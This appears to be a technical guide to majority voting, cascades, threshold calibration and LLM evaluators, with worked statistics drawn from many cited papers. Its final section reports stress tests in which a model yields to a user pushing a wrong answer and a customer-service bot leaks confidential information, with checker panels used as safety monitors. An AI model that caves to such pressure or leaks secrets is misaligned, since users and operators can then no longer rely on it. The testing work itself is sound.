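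| News summaries, CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-L) | 0.261 | 0.267 | 39% |
| French to English translation (BLEURT) | 0.747 | 0.747 | 61% |
| Trivia without sources, TriviaQA (accuracy) | 75.0% | 80.7% | 14% |

TriviaQA is the exception. Its answers are one to three tokens long and most of the small models were poor at it, so they disagreed constantly, whether or not the best of them was right. A cascade that relied on one small model's confidence in its own output scored 77.6%. The reductions in time assume that the small models run in parallel. Soiffer and colleagues also chose the best ensemble for each task by its results on that task, so an ensemble chosen in advance would probably do a little worse.

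*Latent Self-Consistency* (2025) reports that its agreement score tracks accuracy about as well as an exact vote count on short answers, and also works on long ones. Similarity between answers is less reliable for creative writing, where it favours the most conventional response, and for code, where one wrong character can break a program that otherwise looks identical.

### Agreement between programs

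For code, the solution is to compare the programs' outputs. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) ask a model for many candidate programs and a set of test inputs, without the expected outputs. They run every candidate on every input and group the candidates that match on all of them. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the candidates, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

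Tests can miss a difference. If two programs behave differently on a fraction δ of inputs, the chance that *m* random tests all fail to show it is:

```
(1 − δ)^m
```

If two programs differ on 5% of inputs, the chance that they agree on every test is 7.7% with 50 random inputs and 0.6% with 100. Inputs written by a model aren't random, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

A small sample can also exaggerate agreement. If a model produces a certain behaviour half the time, at least four of five candidates will show it in 19% of samples. With 100 candidates, the chance of an 80% share is below one in 100 million. A larger sample protects against chance agreement but not against a model that usually misreads the task, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that nearly all their remaining errors were misreadings. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, their filter cut the error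 rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold brought it to zero, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the problems. The method assumes that each input has one correct output, so it doesn't suit tasks that accept, for example, a list in any order.

Crashes are the coding equivalent of unreadable answers. A common voting rule discards any program that crashes on any test input. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested this rule with 50 candidates per problem on two sets of short Python tasks, and it scored 19 to 52 percentage points below the best alternative. The rule scored poorly because a model wrote the test inputs, and some are not valid for the task. Correct programs may crash on an invalid input, and if every candidate crashes at least once, no candidates remain. The alternatives keep programs that crash and use their remaining outputs,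 either by treating the crash as another kind of output or by giving the program a smaller vote.

Once the crashes were handled sensibly, the choice of voting rule hardly mattered, but the choice of test inputs did. Asking a model first for categories of input, such as "an empty list", and then for examples of each scored up to 11.3 points higher than using random inputs or the examples in the task description. Even the best rule never scored more than 2.4 points above taking the first valid program, and in some tests it scored slightly below. On tasks this easy, running the programs is mainly useful for showing which problems need a closer look.

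Grouping programs only when their outputs match exactly can still split a vote over one odd input. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead scores each program by how often its outputs match those of the other candidates, averaged over the test inputs. This score is good for choosing a program but riskier as a threshold, since programs that agree on 49 of 50 inputs may disagree on the one that exposes the bug.

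### Five reasoners and three thresholds

With the votes counted, the threshold decides which splits go to the evaluator. The easiest case to work through is the earlier one of five independent reasoners, each right 80% of the time on a two-option question. Separating the unanimous votes from the 4–1 splits gives:

| Vote | Share of questions | Leading answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
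| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |

With a threshold of three votes out of five, the program accepts an answer to every question, and 5.8% of those answers are wrong. At four out of five, it calls the evaluator on 25.6% of questions and accepts a wrong answer on 0.7%. Requiring all five votes to agree raises evaluator calls to 67.2% of questions and lowers accepted errors to 0.03%.

Unanimity looks safest, but the total error also includes the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator's choice always replaces the vote, and that it is right on 85% of the questions it receives. At four out of five, the total error is:

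```
0.7% + 25.6% × 0.15 = 4.5%
```

At unanimity, it is:

```
0.03% + 67.2% × 0.15 = 10.1%
```

The stricter threshold more than doubles the error rate and does worse than never calling the evaluator. On questions without a unanimous vote, the majority is right 91% of the time, but the program sends them to an evaluator that is right 85% of the time.

The best threshold therefore depends on the evaluator. This table shows the total error for evaluators of different accuracy:

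| Threshold | 75% right | 85% right | 95% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | **5.8%** | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 7.1% | **4.5%** | **2.0%** | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 10.1% | 3.4% | **0.7%** |

A simple rule lies behind these figures. It is worth sending a split to the evaluator only if the evaluator is right more often than the leading answer is on that split. In this example, an evaluator needs to be right more than 80% of the time to improve on a 3–2 vote and more than 98.5% of the time to improve on a 4–1 vote. For independent, equally accurate reasoners and two possible answers, the odds that the leader is right are:

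```
(p / (1 − p)) ^ margin
```

With *p* = 0.8, a margin of one vote gives odds of 4 to 1, and a margin of three gives 64 to 1.

The evaluator must also improve accuracy enough to justify the extra calls. If the evaluator is right on 85% of 3–2 splits and the leading answer is right on 80%, every 20 checks remove a net one error on average. Checking these splits is then worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than 20 evaluator calls.

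When real reasoners agree, they are wrong far more often than in the idealised example. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with correctness for 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was always positive but never above 0.6. Among majority answers with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller "nano" model, compared with 0.9% in the example. At that error rate, a mediocre evaluator could improve even on near-unanimous votes. Labelled questions are needed to measure both the error rate for each vote split and the evaluator's accuracy, which is likely to be lower on split votes than on its usual benchmarks.

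Agreement can still help sort questions when it does little to improve the answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents that work through a task in several steps, and found that taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by only 0 to 2 points. For three of the four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%. This left 38% to 46% of those models' questions unanswered, and these would go to an evaluator.

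### Agreement-based cascading

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, analyse the case where the "evaluator" is simply a larger model that answers the question itself. A panel of *k* small models votes first. The rule is:

```
votes for leader / k > θ    accept the leader
votes for leader / k ≤ θ    ask the large model
```

Here the large model is used when the share equals θ, while the loop at the start accepts an answer whose share equals its threshold T. With five voters, T = 0.8 therefore accepts the same answers as any θ from 0.6 up to, but not including, 0.8.

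Kolawole and colleagues call a rule *safe* if it rarely accepts a wrong answer:

```
P(accepted and wrong) ≤ ε
```

This probability is over all questions, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher than ε. If ε is 1% and the panel accepts a tenth of the questions, up to 10% of the accepted answers could be wrong. The paper's appendix at one point treats ε as the error rate among accepted answers, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

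A safe rule does guarantee that the cascade's error rate is at most the large model's error rate plus ε. The proof is short. The cascade can be wrong in two ways:

- The panel's answer is accepted and wrong. By definition, this happens on at most a fraction ε of questions.
- The question goes to the large model, which gets it wrong. This can't happen more often than the large model is wrong over all questions.

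Adding the two gives the bound. An exact version shows when the cascade actually beats the large model:

```
cascade error − large model's error
    = P(accepted) × (panel's error on accepted questions
                     − large model's error on the same questions)
```

The cascade and the large model give the same answers to questions that go to the large model, so their error rates can differ only because of the questions the panel accepts. In the five-reasoner example, the panel accepts 74.4% of questions and gets 0.9% of those wrong. If the large model would get 2% of those accepted questions wrong, the cascade's overall error rate is 0.8 percentage points lower than the large model's.

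The average cost, as a fraction of always using the large model, is:

```
k^(1 − a) × γ + P(large model called)
```

γ is the price of one small model relative to the large one. The exponent allows for running the panel in parallel: *a* is 0 if every small model adds its full cost and 1 if the whole panel costs no more than a single member. (The paper's cost proposition prints this exponent incorrectly; the version here follows from its own cost model.) With three small models at a twenty-fifth of the large model's price, run in sequence, and a trigger rate of 30%, the cost is 3/25 + 0.3, or 42%. If each small model costs half as much as the large one, the cost rises to 180%, and the cascade is a waste of money.

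To set θ, Kolawole and colleagues take about 100 labelled questions and find, for each possible θ, the fraction that the panel would accept and get wrong. Any θ that keeps this fraction at or below ε qualifies, and the lowest of these saves the most evaluator checks. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the estimated threshold changed little when they used more examples. Still, 100 questions is a small sample for a strict limit, because even if the panel accepts no wrong answers in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 3% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

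The savings vary widely with the setting. When small models ran on a phone or similar device and the large one ran in the cloud, communication costs fell 14-fold on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, which is consistent with the small models settling 93% of the reviews and sending only 7% to the cloud. For models accessed through a paid service, the cascade matched the accuracy of rival cascades, including the one by Yue and colleagues, at between a half and a twenty-fifth of the price. At September 2024 prices, the three cheapest models together cost $0.58 per million tokens and the largest cost $5.00.

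The savings on rented hardware deserve a closer look. The published figures multiply the hourly price of each level's processor by the share of questions that finish at that level. But a question that finishes at the second level has already used the first. Charging for every level a question passes through gives the middle column:

| Task | Published cost per hour | Including earlier levels | Best single model |
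|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | $0.79 | $1.20 | $2.49 |
| ImageNet (images) | $0.74 | $1.13 | $1.29 |
| SWAG (multiple choice) | $0.59 | $0.73 | $0.80 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | $0.52 | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Twitter financial news | $0.61 | $0.78 | $0.80 |

The saving remains large for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but shrinks to about 12% for ImageNet and almost disappears for the financial news, where 35% of questions reached the second level and the two levels were too close in price to save much.

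### Setting a threshold to meet an error limit

A builder who wants to promise that no more than, say, 5% of accepted answers are wrong can't rely on votes alone. Extra samples reinforce a model's most likely answer whether it is right or wrong, and *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the votes can't distinguish the two cases. Labelled questions can, because their correct answers are known.

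The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold that keeps errors under 5% on the labelled set. This fails about half the time, since a threshold can easily look slightly better on a sample than it really is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that allows for luck. The builder chooses an error limit α and a tolerated risk δ that the promise turns out to be false. Then, starting from the strictest threshold:

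1. Count the labelled questions that the threshold accepts (*n*) and how many of those are wrong (*w*).
2. Work out the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result:

```
upper bound = largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ
```

3. If the upper bound is at most α, move to the next threshold down. If not, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented example with 500 labelled questions, five reasoners, a 5% limit and δ = 10%:

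| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% | Pass |
| 4 of 5 | 340 | 14 | 4.1% | 5.9% | Fail |

The program has to require unanimity until someone labels more questions. The 4.1% estimate for four out of five is below the limit, but its upper bound is above the limit.

For any single threshold, the true error rate exceeds the upper bound with probability at most δ. Testing several thresholds would normally increase the risk of a mistake, but testing them in a fixed order prevents this. The procedure can only end on a threshold whose true error rate is above α if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of this is at most δ.

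Strict error limits require many labelled questions. At δ = 10%, even if none of the accepted answers is wrong, it takes 45 accepted questions to support a 5% limit, 230 for 1% and about 2,300 for 0.1%. If only a third of questions produce a unanimous vote, a 1% limit on unanimous answers requires nearly 700 labelled questions.

Jung and colleagues developed the method for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, so an "error" in their tests is a disagreement with human annotators. Their confidence score is close to a vote share. It averages a judge's probabilities over several prompts, each containing example choices from a different person or set of comparisons. They split the data at random 1,000 times, with 500 examples for calibration, and checked how often each method met its target:

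| Method | Summaries, 90% target: met | Answered | Chatbot replies, 85% target: met | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold set equal to the target | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that worked on the sample | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Upper bound, three judges from cheap to expensive | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The upper-bound method met its guarantee with δ = 10% and answered about as many questions as the obvious method. For the chatbot replies, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. To extend the guarantee to a series of judges, Jung and colleagues divide δ equally among them and calibrate each judge only on the examples that earlier judges passed to it.

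The guarantee covers accepted answers but not the evaluator's errors. To control the total error, a builder can run the evaluator once on every labelled question and work out what the whole scheme would have answered at each threshold. The same upper bound then applies, with *n* equal to the total number of labelled questions.

### When the questions change

All this assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that 2% of the questions with a unanimous vote contain a trap that fools the panel half the time, and that the panel gets 1% of the others wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is then 2.0%. If the share of trap questions rises to 10%, the error rate rises to 5.9%, even with the same threshold and reasoners. The trigger rate may not change, because the votes on the new errors are also unanimous.

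Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on chatbot replies from one group of models and testing on replies from another. The method still met every target in more than 90% of trials, though at the 85% target it answered 55.4% of the questions, down from 63.2%. The people asking and the kinds of question stayed the same, so the test is weak evidence for how well the method would handle a move from, for example, school maths to tax law. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that the error rate at a given level of agreement differs between models and between benchmarks, so a threshold set on one shouldn't be carried over to another. A new model, a rewritten prompt, a different number of reasoners or a change to the code that matches answers is also a reason to calibrate again.

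### Voting compared with consensus

The threshold rules so far assume that reasoners answer separately. When agents talk first, a builder can let them vote at the end or keep them talking until enough agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules and three consensus rules, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Each debate had three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same model. Under the voting rules, agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. Under the consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended once enough did.

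These are the average scores for each family of rules, with a single model using chain of thought for comparison. The voting averages exclude approval voting, for reasons given below.

| Task | 8B: single | Voting | Consensus | 70B: single | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
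| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks, based on their results for the smaller model, Llama 3 8B. With that model, voting led by 13.2 points on average on reasoning tasks, and consensus led by 2.8 on knowledge tasks. The results for the 70B model support the recommendation much less. Two-thirds of the 8B model's voting advantage came from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, where the model failed to follow the prompt both alone and under the consensus rules. The 70B model followed the prompt, and consensus did slightly better than voting on MuSR. Across the three reasoning tasks,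 voting with the 70B model leads by only 4.4 points, all of it from SQuAD 2.0 and StrategyQA. On knowledge tasks, consensus leads by 0.7 points, and a single 70B model beats both methods.

SQuAD 2.0 is the one task with a large gap for both models. It asks questions about a passage that doesn't always contain the answer. With the 8B model, voting did better when the passage contained the answer and consensus did better when it didn't, with the strictest consensus rule doing best. This suggests that requiring agreement makes agents more willing to say they don't know, which helps or hurts depending on how often that is the right reply.

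The level of agreement required made little difference, partly because there were only three agents. "More than 50%" and "more than 66%" both mean two out of three, and on MMLU the two rules ended 80.0% and 79.3% of debates in the first round. Requiring unanimity ended 59.5% that early and scored about the same. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but the voting rules required at least three.

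Approval voting, which lets an agent support as many answers as it likes, failed because the agents tended to approve nearly everything. The votes tied, and 59% of debates on MMLU reached the five-round limit without a decision. Simple voting, which lets each agent support only one answer, avoids most of these ties and settled 99% of the debates on the first vote.

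## Choosing the evaluator and what it sees

The main candidates for the evaluator are:

| Evaluator | What it can add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | A second look, with no new model to run | Tends to repeat the reasoners' mistakes |
| A different model of similar strength | Different mistakes | May know no more than the reasoners |
| A stronger model | Knowledge and skill that the reasoners lack | Costs more, and might do as well answering alone |
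| A panel of models | Several judgments to count | Multiplies the cost, and the judges share errors |
| A program or proof checker | A definite result | Exists only for some tasks |
| A person | Outside knowledge and accountability | Slow and expensive |

A program is usually the best evaluator when it can check the answer. To check a finished Sudoku, a program looks for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes almost no time and requires no judgment. A proof checker such as Lean does the same for mathematics written in its formal language, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. When a check is this fast, there is little reason not to run it on every answer, even when the reasoners all agree.

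At the other extreme, the evaluator is a person. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that experts spent 200 hours labelling about 5,060 comments that models had written on students' code, or a little over two minutes per comment. At that pace, a scheme that handles 1,000 questions a day and sends 30% of them to a person would need about 12 hours of human work a day.

Most builders therefore end up choosing among models, and the cheapest option is to let the reasoner check its own answers.

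### Self-checking and independent checking

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit with a quantity they call verifier gain:

```
gain = fraction of accepted answers that are right
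       − fraction of all answers that are right
```

An evaluator's accuracy can be misleading. If a reasoner is right 90% of the time, an evaluator that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. If a reasoner is right 60% of the time and an evaluator approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it approves 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the reasoner's 60%. If the evaluator approves 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

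Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the questions were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. One possible reason self-checking helped least is that newer models already check their work as they write, so a second pass by the same model finds little more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

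Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity between models' written solutions and found that evaluators approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. A builder can measure this similarity before choosing an evaluator.

Gains were larger on maths and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. They were smaller on factual questions, because an evaluator needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it. For these questions, an evaluator that can look things up is probably better than another model working from memory.

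### The Explicit Strategy Verification experiment

The November 2026 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is the closest test of the scheme in this setting, because it changes the evaluator and keeps everything else the same. Their method, Explicit Strategy Verification (ESV), calls a checker only when a small model's four answers differ. The check works as follows:

1. The checker receives one solution for each distinct answer. For each solution, it names the strategy, quotes the facts from the question that the strategy relies on, and marks whether the solution used them correctly. It also lists the conditions that the strategy requires and marks whether they hold. Finally, it finds the first step where the solutions diverge and labels each solution sound or flawed.
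2. A fixed rule picks the solution that passed every check. If several passed, the one with the most votes wins. If none did, the majority answer stands.

The reasoners were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B. The independent checker was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that is roughly ten to thirty times larger. For comparison, each small model also checked its own solutions with the same prompt and rule. In a third arrangement, gpt-oss-120b received the same solutions but could reason freely and name the best one, or none.

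The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and the maths part of JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam). These are the accuracies in %:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| ESV, small model checks itself | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| ESV, gpt-oss-120b checks | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| Free-form judging by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
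| Right answer among the four | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

With the independent checker, ESV scored 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than the majority vote. With self-checking, it scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than the vote, though the drop on JEEBench could be due to chance. On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong majority answers but replaced 57 right ones with wrong ones, while the independent checker corrected 61 and replaced 2.

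The small models were poor at telling their good solutions from their bad ones. On split votes in GSM8K, they approved 57% of right solutions and 37% of wrong ones, compared with 87% and 2% for gpt-oss-120b. On JEEBench, the small models approved 45% of right solutions and 43% of wrong ones, so their approval was almost no evidence that a solution was right. Agrawal and colleagues use the ratio of the two approval rates to decide when a verdict justifies overturning the vote.

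Quoting the question did not prevent these mistakes. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The small model copied that clause word for word, then approved a solution that applied the $4 charge to every mowing.

#### Why the free-form judge did better

Free-form judging beat ESV by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, even though both used the same checker and solutions. ESV often approved no solution, which left the majority answer in place. On JEEBench, the majority was wrong but another answer was right in 138 cases, and ESV approved no solution in 109 of them.

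Agrawal and colleagues relaxed the fixed rule to rely on the checker's overall verdict alone, and the results did not change, so the rule was not the cause of the poor results. The checker marked more correct solutions as flawed as the problems got harder, and the researchers could not establish why. The structured form did give useful descriptions of errors on GSM8K, which may help with debugging a system. For choosing answers, a builder should start with free-form judging.

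#### Problems that the checker had already solved

About half of the questions were altered versions of the originals, written by another model to make the obvious strategy fail or to change the answer. An altered question entered the test only if two models, one of them gpt-oss-120b, could solve it, which gave the checker an advantage on that half.

On the original, unfiltered benchmarks, ESV still beat the vote by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, and free-form judging beat it by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2, so the filtering doesn't explain the result. The JEEBench figures deserve less weight than the others because Agrawal and colleagues used that benchmark while developing the method.

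#### What it cost

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that skipped the checker | 74.1% | 38.4% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous answers that were wrong | 2.0% | 4.0% | 46.2% |
| Extra tokens, ESV | 43.6% | 82.9% | 100.3% |
| Extra tokens, free-form judging | 20.7% | 48.7% | 68.5% |

Extra tokens are given as a percentage of the tokens used to draw four answers. Skipping unanimous questions saved many tokens on GSM8K, where ESV would otherwise have added 168%. On JEEBench it saved few, and nearly half of the answers that skipped the check were wrong. These figures count every token equally, so they understate the added cost if the checker costs more per token. The check also raised the average wait on GSM8K from 6.5 seconds to 10.0 with free-form judging and 13.7 with ESV.

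#### What the experiment left out

Agrawal and colleagues did not test spending the extra computation on more samples from the small model instead. More samples would probably not have closed the gap, since going from three to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points.

More seriously, they also did not test how well gpt-oss-120b answers the questions alone. If it beats the whole scheme, a builder has no reason to run the small models unless the large one is too expensive to use on every question. The experiment also can't show whether the checker succeeded because it was larger, came from a different family or had been trained to reason.

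An evaluator can improve accuracy less when the reasoners are stronger. With three models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the majority vote on GSM8K was right 96.9% of the time, and at least one of the four answers was right 99.0% of the time. Even a perfect evaluator could have added only 2.1 points, so Agrawal and colleagues did not run one in this setting.

### What to show the evaluator

A good starting point is the input that the free-form judge received:

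- the original question;
- one full solution for each distinct answer, in arbitrary order;
- no vote counts;
- a statement that at most one solution is right and all may be wrong;
- permission to choose none.

Hiding the vote counts from the evaluator keeps its judgment separate from the vote. If the evaluator sees that three of four reasoners chose an answer, it may defer to them, and its approval adds no new evidence. The program still has the counts and can combine them with the evaluator's verdict afterwards. Hiding the counts is a sensible precaution, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test the same evaluator with the counts visible, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

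Some judges change their choice when the same candidates appear in a different order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this happened 32% of the time with Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of the time with stronger MiniMax models. Randomizing the order prevents the majority answer from consistently benefiting from its position. For important questions, the program can ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a changed verdict as no verdict.

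An evaluator should sometimes see less than the reasoners did. If a misleading document or a pushy user caused the reasoners' error, showing the evaluator the same material may cause it to make the same error.

### Showing only where the solutions diverge

Long solutions are expensive to read, and most of their steps may be identical. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system called AgentAuditor that shows the evaluator only the points of disagreement:

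1. A program splits each agent's solution into short steps.
2. It merges similar steps into a tree. Solutions share a path while they agree and branch where they differ.
3. At each fork, the evaluator sees the shared steps that lead up to it and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the better-supported branch.
4. The process continues until one answer remains. The system can also keep several branches open and compare their final answers at the end.

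In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four slices of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted the host as a seventh eater. Both solutions read smoothly, but each contains one bad step that is easy to spot next to the alternative.

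Unlike ESV, AgentAuditor shows the evaluator how many agents support each branch, along with an instruction to judge the reasoning and ignore popularity. To make the evaluator follow that instruction, Yang and colleagues trained it on forks with one right and one wrong branch, balanced so that popularity was a poor predictor of the right branch.

The table gives the most relevant results, with accuracy (in %) split between questions where the majority was right and questions where it was wrong but another agent was right. AMC is a set of American maths competition problems.

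| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary judge, full solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Judge solves the question again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor selected about two-thirds of the correct minority answers, while the ordinary judge selected almost none. The gap on AMC is much smaller and may be a single question, since the two scores are consistent with 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11. AgentAuditor also used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge.

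The comparison combines two changes, the shorter input and the special training. Yang and colleagues separated them in a further test on questions of fact, with three agents per question:

| | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary judge | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

About half of the trained auditor's advantage over the ordinary judge came from what it saw, and half came from training. On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge rescued more right minority answers than the auditor (53% against 48%). It scored lower overall because it overturned the majority on 46% of split votes, against the auditor's 26%, and replaced more right answers with wrong ones.

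When the majority was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. An evaluator that can only pick one of the agents' answers can't correct these errors, which is a good reason to let it reject all the answers.

AgentAuditor's gains over the vote also shrank with better agents. On GSM8K, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B. When the evaluator is strong and the solutions are a page or less, showing it the full text is simpler and worked well for Agrawal and colleagues. Building a tree makes more sense when the solutions are long or the evaluator is small enough to train.

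### Panels need their own threshold

Several evaluators can vote on whether to approve an answer, but the reasoners' threshold is wrong for this vote because evaluators choose only between "approve" and "reject", and models tend to approve.

Jain and colleagues measured this tendency. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model judged the comments from all 14. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

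With judges like these, a majority almost never rejects anything. Suppose 14 independent judges each object to 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones:

| Objections needed to reject | Invalid comments rejected | Valid comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 14 | 4% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 of 14 | 48% | 0.2% |

Jain and colleagues call the second kind of rule a *minority veto*. A threshold of four objections worked best in their data. It rejected 30.9% of invalid comments and 4.5% of valid ones, while a plain majority rejected 19.2% of invalid comments. The veto caught fewer invalid comments than the calculation predicts because the judges often missed the same ones. All 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

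Plain majority also handled missing judgments poorly. About 9.7% of the judgments were missing or unreadable, and a comment needed eight approvals to count as valid, so each missing judgment had the same effect as an objection. The study aimed to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid, and the majority's estimate was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. This maximum error fell to 4.8 points after Jain and colleagues recovered most of the missing judgments. The veto counts only explicit objections, so missing judgments hardly affected it, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

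That figure overstates how well the veto would check individual answers. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would reject 23 of them along with 42 valid comments, and accept the other 52 invalid ones. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in the estimate, which is 93.5% valid against a true 92.5%. But nearly two-thirds of the rejected comments are valid. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the university group behind the study, advises treating a flagged output as "suspect". In this scheme, that would mean sending it to a better evaluator instead of discarding it.

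Jain and colleagues needed labelled comments to find the number four, and a new panel would need its own.

### Choosing the number of checkers and approvals

A panel's threshold can also come from a formula. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a paper for an August 2026 workshop, Watts and Sokol study a loop with one generator and *n* checkers. If at least *k* checkers approve the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the generator starts again.

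If each checker independently approves an output with probability *a*, the output passes with probability:

```
pass(a) = sum over i = k to n of  C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*. Let *b* be the fraction of generated outputs that are bad, and let checkers approve good outputs with probability *g* and bad ones with probability *h*. Then:

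```
accepted  = b × pass(h) + (1 − b) × pass(g)
failures  = b × pass(h) / accepted
cost      = (1 + n × c) / accepted
```

Here costs are expressed as multiples of the cost of generating one output without checks, and *c* is the cost of one check.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem and then faced a scripted user who insisted on a wrong answer. It ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. The checkers were copies of the same model, but they saw only the question and the final answer, without the user's objection. They approved 72.9% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong ones, and each check cost 29% as much as generating an answer. With six checkers, the formulas give:

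| Approvals required | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14.9 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 48.3 |

Watts and Sokol report requiring four approvals and finding that 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at a cost of 6.6. Those results fit the row for three approvals, as do the paper's predictions (15.5% and 6.4). Either the experiment used a threshold of three or the paper counts approvals differently from its own formula. For a builder who uses the formulas, the calculation is a better guide than the stated threshold.

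The second test involved a customer-service bot that had to keep a piece of information confidential. It failed in 22% of an initial sample of 50 replies. With six checkers, 3.2% of 1,000 accepted replies were failures. The paper again states a threshold of four, but its predicted failure rate of 2.2% again matches a threshold of three. The checkers rejected 137 replies, only one of them wrongly.

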